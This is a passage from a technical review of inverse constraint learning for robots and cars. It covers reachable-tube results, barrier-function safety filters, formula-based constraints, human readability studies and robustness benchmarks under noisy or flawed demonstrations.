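The researchers also tested an idealised imitator that chose the best of the demonstrated policies for each new reward. It was safe when only the task changed, but in the driving test it got much less reward than CoCoRL because none of the demonstrators had driven straight on. It became unsafe when the dynamics changed.

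The IRL versions all added their penalties to the new reward without adjusting the weight, so these tests do not rule out reuse with a new λ. With several soft limits, though, one multiplier may not be enough. Suppose a learned penalty is 1 for speeding and 3 for driving too close, and each has its own budget. A new λ scales both penalties together, so it cannot change their ratio. If the next task makes speeding more rewarding but not driving too close, the agent needs a separate multiplier for each limit, but a single merged penalty does not contain the information needed to separate the two penalties.

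## Whether the learned constraint can be read and means what it seems to

If users could read the separate limits off a learned penalty, they could give each one its own multiplier. Researchers often promise this kind of insight under the name of interpretability, but the word covers several claims:

- Each output has a fixed meaning, such as "allowed" or "forbidden".
- A person can inspect the function and work out what it forbids.
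- The function forbids the same things as the rule the expert followed.

A function that can only forbid has a largely fixed meaning. A cost of zero means that a state-action pair has no penalty, and under a budget of zero, any positive cost forbids the pair. Only intermediate values are ambiguous, because a low ζ can also reflect a preference between allowed routes.

A GAIL discriminator has no such fixed points, because its output for a given state-action pair changes as the learner improves. AIRL's f is more stable, but it reflects how likely the expert is to take an action, so no particular value marks the action as forbidden. Even the state-only reward that Fu and colleagues recover is known only up to a constant, so it can rank states but has no zero point that separates allowed states from forbidden ones.

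The learned functions in all these cases are hard to inspect because they are usually neural networks. They also often fail to match the expert's rule, even with perfect data.

### States from which failure is inevitable

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². From a speed of v m/s it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. A car that is 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s has not touched anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

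Control engineers call the states in which the car has hit the wall the failure set. A state is safe if some way of controlling the system avoids the failure set forever, despite any disturbances such as wind or friction. The backward reachable tube contains all other states, including the failure set itself, and here consists of every state with a distance below v²/10. If wet patches could reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the tube would extend to 50 m at 20 m/s.

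Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that under ideal conditions constraint learning recovers the tube, not the failure set. Their Lemma 4.1 shows that maximising some measure of performance while avoiding the failure set has the same solutions as maximising it while avoiding the tube. A policy that enters the tube goes on to fail, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. Conversely, the tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube also avoids failure. A driver who only wants to miss the wall and one who wants to keep a full braking distance therefore drive identically, and we can't tell from safe demonstrations which constraint a driver is following.

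The first half of this proof assumes a worst-case disturbance and an episode long enough for the failure to happen. Under a milder disturbance, an expert could cross the edge of the tube without failing.

Theorem 4.2 then shows which of the two sets the learner finds. It considers one task and a constraint that can be any function of the state:

1. Start with a constraint that forbids nothing, and train a learner to maximise the task reward plus entropy. The entropy term gives every state some probability of a visit.
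2. Train a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's. The best one is c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)).
3. The expert also maximises reward plus entropy, but under the true constraint. It never enters the tube, and it visits every state outside the tube with some probability.
4. The ratio is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so the states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

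One round is enough. Only an infinite cost counts as a ban here, so a state with a learner occupancy of 0.3 and an expert occupancy of 0.1 is allowed, even though its cost is 1.1.

This proof does not use the forbid-only restriction. The cost c equals log((1 − D)/D), where D is the ideal discriminator. This is AIRL's reward with the sign reversed, and it is infinite exactly where D is 0. A GAIL discriminator trained against a learner that still visits every state would identify the same states. It could stop identifying them once the learner no longer enters the tube, whereas Kim and colleagues' game, which Qadri and colleagues analyse, keeps the evidence from earlier policies.

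The learner in the proof also doesn't need the task reward, since any policy that visits every state would be enough. The reward matters when data are limited, because it concentrates the learner's samples where breaking the rule increases reward.

The strongest assumption is that the expert visits every safe state. With finite demonstrations, the ideal classifier also bans the safe states they miss. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of several tasks relax this requirement. Even unlimited demonstrations would not cover safe states that the expert can reach only through the tube.

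### A test with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car, modeled by its position and heading. The car had to drive between various points without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it at up to 0.6 along each axis. It moved forward at 0.6 by default. The controls of an agile version could raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and turn the car at a rate of up to 1.5, while a less agile version was limited to 0.7 for both.

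These numbers make a large difference near the obstacle. Suppose each car is heading straight for it along one axis, with the disturbance pushing the same way. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, so it still backs away at 0.3. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance carries it forward at 0.5 and it has to turn away in time. Its tube is therefore larger.

The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations for different starts and goals, ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, and marked a state as unsafe if the network's output, which ranged from −1 to 1, exceeded 0.6. They then computed the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of 8 million cells. The learned sets resembled the tubes for both cars. The paper also reports accuracy, precision and recall over three seeds, but according to the caption, these compare the learned sets with the failure set, so they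 are hard to use as evidence about the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations, since the computation required limited how many tasks they could include.

For a sufficiently agile robot, the tube barely extends beyond the failure set. Qadri and colleagues think the frequent use of such robots has created the impression that constraint learning recovers the failure set itself. The near-exact recovery of linear limits on the Ant is not a counterexample, because the learned function was restricted to a threshold or a straight boundary and could hardly have represented a tube.

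### When the brakes change

A constraint learned from the car with 5 m/s² brakes forbids being closer than 40 m at 20 m/s. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 m to stop, so the old constraint makes it too cautious.

A car with brakes half as strong needs 80 m to stop. At 60 m, the old constraint still allows the car's state although a crash is inevitable, so an allowed state is no longer necessarily safe. Constrained reinforcement learning on the new car can correct for this, because every run from that state later enters a forbidden one, and the policy learns to brake earlier. A filter that checks only the current state would not intervene at 60 m.

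Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint learned from a moderately agile system to make a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow from their assumption that the more agile system has the smaller tube. Any manoeuvre that keeps the less agile car out of its own tube also keeps it out of the smaller one. For example, if the less agile car starts braking from 20 m/s at a distance of 80 m, it is still 20 m away when it has slowed to 10 m/s, and the learned constraint requires only 10 m at that speed. The learned constraint therefore doesn't make the less agile car too cautious, provided its policy plans ahead.

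With AIRL, it seemed possible to learn a function that doesn't depend on the dynamics at all. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could also depend on actions led the point back to the old path, which was now blocked.

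Qadri and colleagues liken the failure set to a reward and the tube to a value function, which is easier to act on but depends on the dynamics. AIRL separates the reward from the value function by restricting the reward to states, but a constraint restricted to states can still describe the tube, because "distance below v²/10" is a function of the state. Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case because their proof subtracts one value function from another, and a ban on either the wall or the whole tube makes every value in the tube minus infinity.

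Demonstrations under several dynamics provide more information. Earlier work guaranteed that a reward learned from two experts would transfer if the experts share the same reward and their dynamics differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this guarantee requires full access to the experts' policies and fails when the learner has only demonstrations, and it gives an algorithm with guarantees for that case. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations by choosing which dynamics to sample next. Its method first cycles through all the available dynamics, then picks those that most reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

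For constraints, Qadri and colleagues propose learning one function per system and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid, but they have not tested this. For three cars travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5, 10 and 20 m/s², the tubes reach 40, 20 and 10 m, so their intersection is the tube of the car with the best brakes. Combining systems helps more when they differ in kind, such as one car that brakes well and another that turns well. It also adds a risk, because if a single network wrongly allows part of the failure set, the combined constraint allows that part for every system.

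Another option is to limit what the function can depend on. Careful drivers stop at every distance from a wall, so a function that receives only the distance would forbid only the wall. When the constraint's form is known in advance, a version of Zhang and colleagues' method fits the few unknown parameters with a mixed-integer program. They also analyse how errors in the learned dynamics affect the result. Such parameters are easier to inspect than a network, but the user has to know the right form.

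### Turning the tube into a safety filter

The tube is what an engineer needs for a safety filter, which must intervene before failure becomes inevitable. The filter should therefore already treat the car 35 m from the wall as unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on the result by Qadri and colleagues to train such a filter.

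A control barrier function B(x) is positive in the interior of a safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter allows B to fall only at a limited rate that shrinks as B approaches zero:

dB/dt ≥ −α(B).

If α(B) = B, then B may fall by at most 2 per second where it equals 2, and by at most 0.1 per second where it equals 0.1. At each moment, the filter takes the control an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy this inequality. This works only if the system can stay in the safe set forever, and the largest such set is everything outside the tube.

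The method, ICL-CBF, needs the system's dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task without regard to safety. The reference controller takes the place of a task reward, so the policy step requires no reinforcement learning:

1. Run the reference controller from random starts, and label each state unsafe if the constraint network's output c is at least a threshold δ.
2. Train B to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the inequality on safe transitions.
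3. Run the reference controller with the resulting filter.
4. Retrain c with Kim and colleagues' least-squares fit, using the filtered runs as the learner's samples, and repeat.

To save time, the researchers usually trained B only in the last round. In earlier rounds they searched a grid of controls for the one closest to the reference that did not lead to a forbidden state.

They compared ICL-CBF with ROCBF, which treats the boundary of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a barrier function trained on true safety labels. Each cell gives the collision rate and then the success rate:

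| Task | ICL-CBF | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% | 0% / 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| Car | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69.3% / 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% | 75.0% / 0% |

The learned labels worked about as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but not on the quadrotor. Training B in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels, and took about 25% more training time. The tests also favour the method, because the experts followed the same reference controller and deviated from it only for safety. The researchers note that if an expert deviates for other reasons, the learned constraint becomes too strict.

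The learned function can be far from the rule, as the point robot example shows. This robot can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle. The network marked the obstacle correctly but also marked the distant areas the demonstrations did not cover.

The boundary between safe and unsafe is also partly a tuning choice, because it depends heavily on the threshold δ, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. If both data sets have equal weight, the best least-squares fit exceeds 0.6 only for states that the filtered runs visit more than four times as often as the expert. With a threshold of 0.3, a state counts as unsafe even if the filtered runs visit it only twice as often.

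### Constraints written as formulas

Some methods replace the network with a formula to make the constraint easier to inspect. *ILCL* keeps the game between a policy and a constraint, but it searches for the constraint among formulas in temporal logic. These formulas combine comparisons, such as "the distance to red exceeds 0.2", with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They can express rules about order, such as staying away from blue until reaching green, which no function of the current position alone can represent.

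A genetic algorithm searches for the formula. It represents each candidate as a tree, swaps branches between good candidates, and makes random changes. A formula's score is the share of all earlier learner trajectories that it rejects, or zero if any demonstration breaks it. For example, a formula that accepts all the demonstrations and rejects 60 of 100 learner trajectories scores 0.6. A penalty on large trees favours short formulas.

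The policy player then maximises the task reward under the best formula. Since the formula depends on the past, ILCL adds a record of progress through the formula to the state. It also scores how badly a whole run violates the formula and spreads that score evenly over the steps.

The researchers tested ILCL on two navigation tasks, on wiping a surface and on inserting a peg into a shallow hole. They published one learned formula per task and estimated how often runs that obey it still break the true rule:

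| Task | True rule | Learned formula | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with avoidance | stay over 0.2 from red, and over 0.25 from blue until within 0.08 of green | same structure, with 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 | 1.3% |
| Navigation in order | visit red, then green, then blue | (eventually blue, until green) until red | 18.5% |
| Wiping | no contact before the start point, firm contact after it | different structure, similar thresholds | 0% |
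| Peg insertion | keep the peg against the hole and the gripper's jaw at set stages | similar structure, plus an upper limit on tilt | 11.2% |

The formula for navigation in order is short but easy to misread as putting red last. It requires that at every step before the robot reaches red, green still lies ahead, and that at every step before it reaches green, blue still lies ahead. This produces the order red, green, blue, apart from a few loopholes. For example, a robot that starts on red has already satisfied the formula and need not visit the other two.

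ILCL's policies broke the true rules less often than those of five other methods. In new environments, the other methods had violation rates above 85.9%, except for a hierarchical version of AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. But the three constraint-learning methods in the comparison judge single state-action pairs and can't represent order, so the results show the value of memory more than that of a readable formula. ILCL itself broke the rule in 63.3% of runs when the researchers tilted the hole to new angles. Most of those violations were slight, and the researchers partly attribute them to the Lagrangian training, which allows some violations in exchange for reward.

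The method also needs features that match the rule, such as the distance to each coloured region. It takes up to five rounds of mining and policy training. On a real robot arm, each new slope of the hole took another 4 hours of policy training.

### Rules from a decision tree

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a simpler approach, which learns a decision tree from the demonstrations alone, without a task reward or a simulator. The tree splits the feature space where the expert's data form separate clusters, until a few boxes enclose the data. Everything outside the boxes is forbidden, and each way of leaving them becomes a rule such as "speed above 1.46".

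The learned constraint begins as a set of rules banning whatever the expert did not do. The researchers then train a policy on the task reward, with a cost of 1 for breaking any rule, and count how often the policy breaks each one. They delete the rules it almost never breaks, reasoning that a reward-seeking learner tends to violate real constraints. In a small navigation example, this reduces six rules to one.

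The paper justifies the boxes by stating that a union of convex sets is convex. This is false, since two rectangles can form an L, which isn't convex. The safety guarantee it takes from Lindner and colleagues therefore doesn't apply. The method still works as a heuristic, because it penalizes each step outside the boxes.

Over 10 seeds on four simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the learned rules came close to the expert's reward and cost. But although all four tasks required the robot to avoid the same kind of hazard, the tree learned stricter rules from pushing a box than from driving to a goal. A point robot's reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5 when it used the pushing rules to drive to a goal, and its cost rose from 26.2 to 54.5 when it used the goal rules to push a box. Deeper trees followed the expert more closely and had lower costs, but with a greater risk of banning harmless behaviour.

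For recordings of German motorway traffic, the paper prints the learned rules in full. They forbid speeds below 20.67 and above 47.47, which, taken as metres per second, are about 74 and 171 km/h. The lower limit may just reflect the slowest traffic in the recordings, and it would forbid slowing down for a jam. Another rule, which Baert and colleagues call debatable, pushes the car to the left when the left lane is empty. The policies had fewer collisions and left the road less often than policies trained with hand-written penalties, so these faults might have gone unnoticed if the constraint had been a neural network. The main benefit of the formula here is that a person can read it and spot a rule no driver would endorse.

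### Whether people understand the formulas

Neither ILCL nor the decision-tree method comes with a test on human readers. The closest evidence concerns temporal logic in general. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic formulas were interpretable, but none had tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

They ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 formulas that constrained a robot team in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. For each formula, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

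Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33% for random guessing. They saw the formulas as symbols, indented English or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Participants tended to err toward approving formulas, and they were more often wrong than right about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped once they had found one winning plan. A reviewer who checked a learned constraint the same way would not notice if it was too lenient.

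The formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, fewer than the motorway rules. But the game was new to everyone, and engineers who know their system might do better. Training alone may not be enough. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) measured 65% accuracy, and neither active-learning exercises nor feedback on them made a significant difference. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to each formula, or asking people to pick the correct formula from several instead of approving a single one.

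## Whether constraint learning withstands flawed demonstrations and noisy dynamics

A reviewer who checks a learned rule against recorded runs may find one in which the expert breaks it. Either the rule is wrong or the expert slipped, and most constraint-learning methods assume that experts never slip. Real recordings contain lapses, and in a noisy environment even a careful expert can end up somewhere forbidden. (The calculations about the driver in this section are the author's own.)

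### One lapse against a hard constraint

Suppose the driver takes the long road on 99 mornings and, late for a meeting, the short road on one. Under the maximum-entropy model with a hard constraint, any trajectory through a forbidden pair has probability zero. The likelihood of the data is a product over trajectories, so a ban on the short road makes it zero. With no ban and β = 0.5, the likelihood is 0.12⁹⁹ × 0.88, which has about 90 zeros after the decimal point. This is still greater than zero, so the one late morning is enough to make forbidding nothing the better fit, despite the other 99.

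A feasibility network avoids the problem because ζ can be small without being zero. With no constraint, the model's odds of the short road against the long one are 7.4 to 1. To match the driver's odds of 1 to 99, ζ for the short road has to be 0.0014, which is close to a ban.

A discriminator also weighs frequencies. If the learner takes the short road every morning and the expert does so on a share v of mornings, the ideal output there is D = v/(1 + v), or about 0.01 for one lapse in a hundred. However, any lapse at all puts a ceiling on the penalty −log D:

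| Expert's mornings on the short road | Best-fitting ζ | Largest discriminator penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | unlimited |
| 1% | 0.0014 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 0.034 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.8 |

GAIL-Constraint cannot scale this penalty up, so once the expert lapses on more than about 2% of mornings, the penalty no longer outweighs the four minutes saved, and the learner takes the short road every day. In ICRL, λ can keep growing, so even the last row's cost of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 can keep the learner off the short road. Neither outcome is entirely stable. When the learner avoids the short road, the only samples from it are the expert's lapses, which push ζ or D back up.

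A soft constraint with a budget of 0.01 trips would allow for the driver's lapse, but someone has to know what budget to set. Kim and colleagues' game takes its budget from the demonstrations and tolerates noisy but safe experts. If the experts break the rule, however, the learner's budget rises by the amount of their violation.

If someone can rank the demonstrations, even those with lapses become useful. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method by Papadimitriou and Brown that fits the constraint so that preferred demonstrations score higher than less preferred ones. The late morning, ranked below the others, would count as evidence for the ban.

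### The benchmark and its 2022 scores

Most tests of robustness use the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which has two motorway tasks and the five simulated robots with position limits. For each task, the researchers trained one agent that was given the constraint and one that was not. They chose limits that the second agent tended to break but the first could satisfy. The first agent then generated the demonstrations, and the researchers normally discarded any run with a violation.

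The motorway tasks replay recorded German traffic in 3,041 scenarios. The car must stay below 40 m/s in one task and at least 20 m from other vehicles in the second. A two-second gap at the average speed would be 60 m, but when the minimum was set to 60 m, even the informed agent kept leaving the road to maintain the gap.

The benchmark compares four methods: GACL, MECL, VICRL, and a binary classifier with a constrained policy step. VICRL is Liu and colleagues' own method. For each state-action pair, its network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03, so the second represents more certainty. VICRL draws a feasibility φ from this distribution and uses 1 − φ as the cost. Liu and colleagues argue that having to satisfy all the sampled constraints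 makes the agent cautious.

VICRL had the highest feasible reward on Half-Cheetah, Ant and the pendulum, MECL on Walker, and GACL on Swimmer. VICRL still broke the limit in 39% of pendulum episodes and 59% of Swimmer episodes. On the motorway, the feasible rewards and violation rates were:

| Method | Speed limit | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| GACL | −19.3 / 14% | −17.0 / 19% |
| Binary classifier | −0.29 / 33% | 3.84 / 33% |
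| MECL | 0.97 / 31% | 2.15 / 41% |
| VICRL | −0.90 / 24% | 4.60 / 31% |

The rewards in the lower three rows have standard deviations of about 11, so only GACL's reward clearly differs from the others. Its car also left the road much more often than the other methods' cars. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce much worse policies. The termination bias of log ζ may also be a cause. GACL had the lowest reward on all four tasks whose episodes can end early, while on the three robots with fixed-length episodes it came first, second and last.

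Enforcing both motorway limits at once reduced rewards considerably without increasing violations. In 7-by-7 gridworlds, most methods matched the expert's policy well, but the constraints they recovered were usually larger than the true ones. The regularisers in MECL and VICRL did little to prevent this.

### Demonstrations that break the rule

Liu and colleagues created flawed demonstrations by having the experts take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one violation. As this share rose, the learners violated the constraint more often and their feasible reward fell. The performance of GACL and the binary classifier worsened most. MECL was the most robust, though its performance fell sharply at 80%.

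Hugessen and colleagues reran the Half-Cheetah test on the same data with GACL, MECL and IRL-Plus. IRL-Plus had done better than the other two on clean demonstrations. GACL earned no feasible reward at any of the three levels. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at each level, but only the difference at 20% was significant. IRL-Plus and MECL both had violation rates near zero at all three levels.

That near-zero rate for MECL is surprising, since the rate in the original benchmark was 40% on the same robot with clean demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The rerun reports interquartile means over five seeds, so one bad run would not show. Variation between runs may be as large as the effect under study.

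The two experiments together still help to separate possible causes:

| Method | Training loss | Multiplier | Learned term can reward | With violating demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | cross-entropy | no | no | fails |
| Binary classifier | cross-entropy | yes | no | deteriorates badly |
| MECL | likelihood gradient | yes | no | mostly holds up |
| IRL-Plus | difference in average cost | no | slightly | holds up |

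The training loss matches the pattern of which methods fail. With cross-entropy, any expert visits to a pair keep its ζ above zero, whereas the other two losses keep lowering a pair's value as long as the learner visits it sufficiently more often than the expert. The forbid-only restriction doesn't explain the failures, because GACL obeys it strictly and IRL-Plus only approximately. The multiplier doesn't explain them either, since one method fails with it and another succeeds without it.

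This interpretation is based on four methods tested on one robot, and IRL-Plus also differs from the others in its learning algorithm, critics and resets. Hugessen and colleagues did not repeat their ablations on the flawed data, so any of these differences could have contributed.

In principle, the restriction could still limit the damage from very bad data. Suppose the driver took the short road on 95% of mornings, more than the 88% that the model predicts with no constraint. A reward learner would fit the excess by adding a bonus to the short road. A forbid-only learner can raise ζ there only to 1, which leaves the task reward unchanged. But it could get the same effect by penalising the long road, so the restriction helps only if the method also keeps costs at zero there. Neither experiment included a learner that could give bonuses, so this is untested.

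The kind of violation probably matters too. Violations caused by random actions often gain the expert nothing. A driver who takes a forbidden short road whenever he is late breaks the rule exactly when it benefits him, which removes the best evidence for the constraint. The percentages also refer to whole trajectories, and one violating step in 1,000 is enough to mark a run as flawed, so the share of bad state-action pairs may be far below 80%.

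### Noise, and how sure to be of a constraint

Noise can cause a violation even when the expert makes no mistake. Suppose roadworks divert the driver past the school on 2% of the mornings when he chooses the long road. If the constraint forbids ever being near the school, the hard-constraint model runs into the same contradiction as before. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a remedy that judges an action by its chance of leading to a forbidden state. With a threshold of 5%, the driver may take the long road but not the short one.

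In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' state at every step. The methods generally kept working until the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for MECL and the binary classifier, because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, doubled that noise to 0.2. Their method, CA-ICRL, lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one:

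1. A network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and returns two fractions, one counting toward "feasible" and one toward "infeasible".
2. The totals define a Beta distribution over the trajectory's feasibility, which the paper interprets as the share of people who would judge it safe.
3. For a confidence of 90%, the method takes the 10th percentile of this distribution, a value that the true share exceeds with 90% probability.
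4. This percentile replaces ζ(τ) in the likelihood and in the constrained policy step.

With one count for "feasible" and none against, the distribution is Beta(2, 1), whose 10th percentile is 0.32. With twenty counts for and none against, it is Beta(21, 1), and the 10th percentile rises to 0.90. At 70% confidence, which uses the 30th percentile, the values are 0.55 and 0.94. A trajectory that resembles few demonstrations therefore looks unsafe, and further demonstrations relax the constraint.

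Over 50 runs per task at 70% confidence, CA-ICRL's violation rate was below 30% on every task except the pendulum. It had fewer violations and more reward than GACL, the binary classifier, ICRL and VICRL, and the differences were statistically significant apart from a few on the pendulum. On Walker, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With confidence fixed at 80%, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 to 300 raised the reward while violations stayed below 20%. A user can therefore tell that more demonstrations are needed when the policy earns too little reward at the required confidence.

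Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as confirmation of the 70% confidence level. But the confidence level concerns whether the learned constraint is strict enough, given limited data, while the violation rate measures how often one policy breaks the true constraint. If the learned constraint failed to forbid just one violation on the most rewarding route, a policy could commit that violation in every episode.

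The pendulum's failure may come from noise that is too large for the task. The cart earns the full reward of 1 per step only at positions below −0.01, and the limit is at −0.015, so the zone that is both safe and fully rewarded is 0.005 wide. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is 40 times that width. If it acts on the cart's position, even an agent that knows the limit could hardly stay in the zone.

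CA-ICRL assumes that every demonstration is feasible, so repeated violations would increase its confidence that the forbidden behaviour is safe. Subramanian and colleagues leave flawed experts to future work. They also acknowledge that the method is slower than its predecessors because it compares every learner trajectory with every demonstration.

### When the simulator is wrong

Noise of a known size is easier to handle than a simulator with incorrect dynamics. Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint depends on the dynamics behind the data, so an error in the dynamics can cause an error in the constraint. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) presents evidence that a gap between training and deployment can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements.

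Its method, AR-ICRL, adds a second policy to training as an opponent, whose interference represents errors in the dynamics. The learner trains to stay safe despite this interference. The method then adjusts the constraint until the learned policies match the demonstrations.

The opponent could also change which behavior the learner attributes to a constraint. Suppose an expert driving toward a wall starts braking 50 m away instead of 40 m because real brakes sometimes fade. A learner whose simulator has perfect brakes cannot explain the extra 10 m and may infer a prohibition. With an opponent in the simulator, the learner would keep the extra distance even without a constraint, so it would have less reason to infer one. If the opponent is too strong, however, the learner can mistake a real prohibition for ordinary caution.

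Ordinary reward learning has a similar remedy. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound how much performance a maximum-entropy learner can lose when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The bound depends on the ℓ₁ distance between the two, which is the sum of the absolute differences in transition probabilities. If a move always succeeds for the expert but fails one time in ten for the learner, the distance for that move is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Their robust method performed more stably than the standard one under such mismatches, in both finite and continuous problems. Protection against wrong dynamics therefore comes from robust policy training, whether or not the learned function is forbid-only.

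### Where the comparison stands in 2026

The strongest of these results on the benchmark's own tasks are CA-ICRL's under heavy noise and IRL-Plus's with demonstrations that violate constraints, both from 2024. Neither paper tested the other's method, so there is no overall winner.

The methods from 2026 use other tests. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL only on demonstrations without violations, but their scores support the idea that learning a distribution makes a learner more cautious. VICRL had a much lower safety cost than ICRL on three of the four tasks, but it earned less reward than ICRL with its best settings on all four.

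Zhang and colleagues kept several of the robots but changed the hidden limits, and their method, CF-KKT, also assumes that the expert obeys them. Part of its reasoning would still hold after some violations. If the expert breaks the limits and earns more reward than any permitted trajectory could, every trajectory that earns even more must also break them, so the method would be right to treat those trajectories as forbidden. If the violation instead lowers the expert's reward, some higher-scoring trajectories may be permitted, and the method would learn to forbid them. In both cases, the rest of its loss treats the expert's violating steps as safe.
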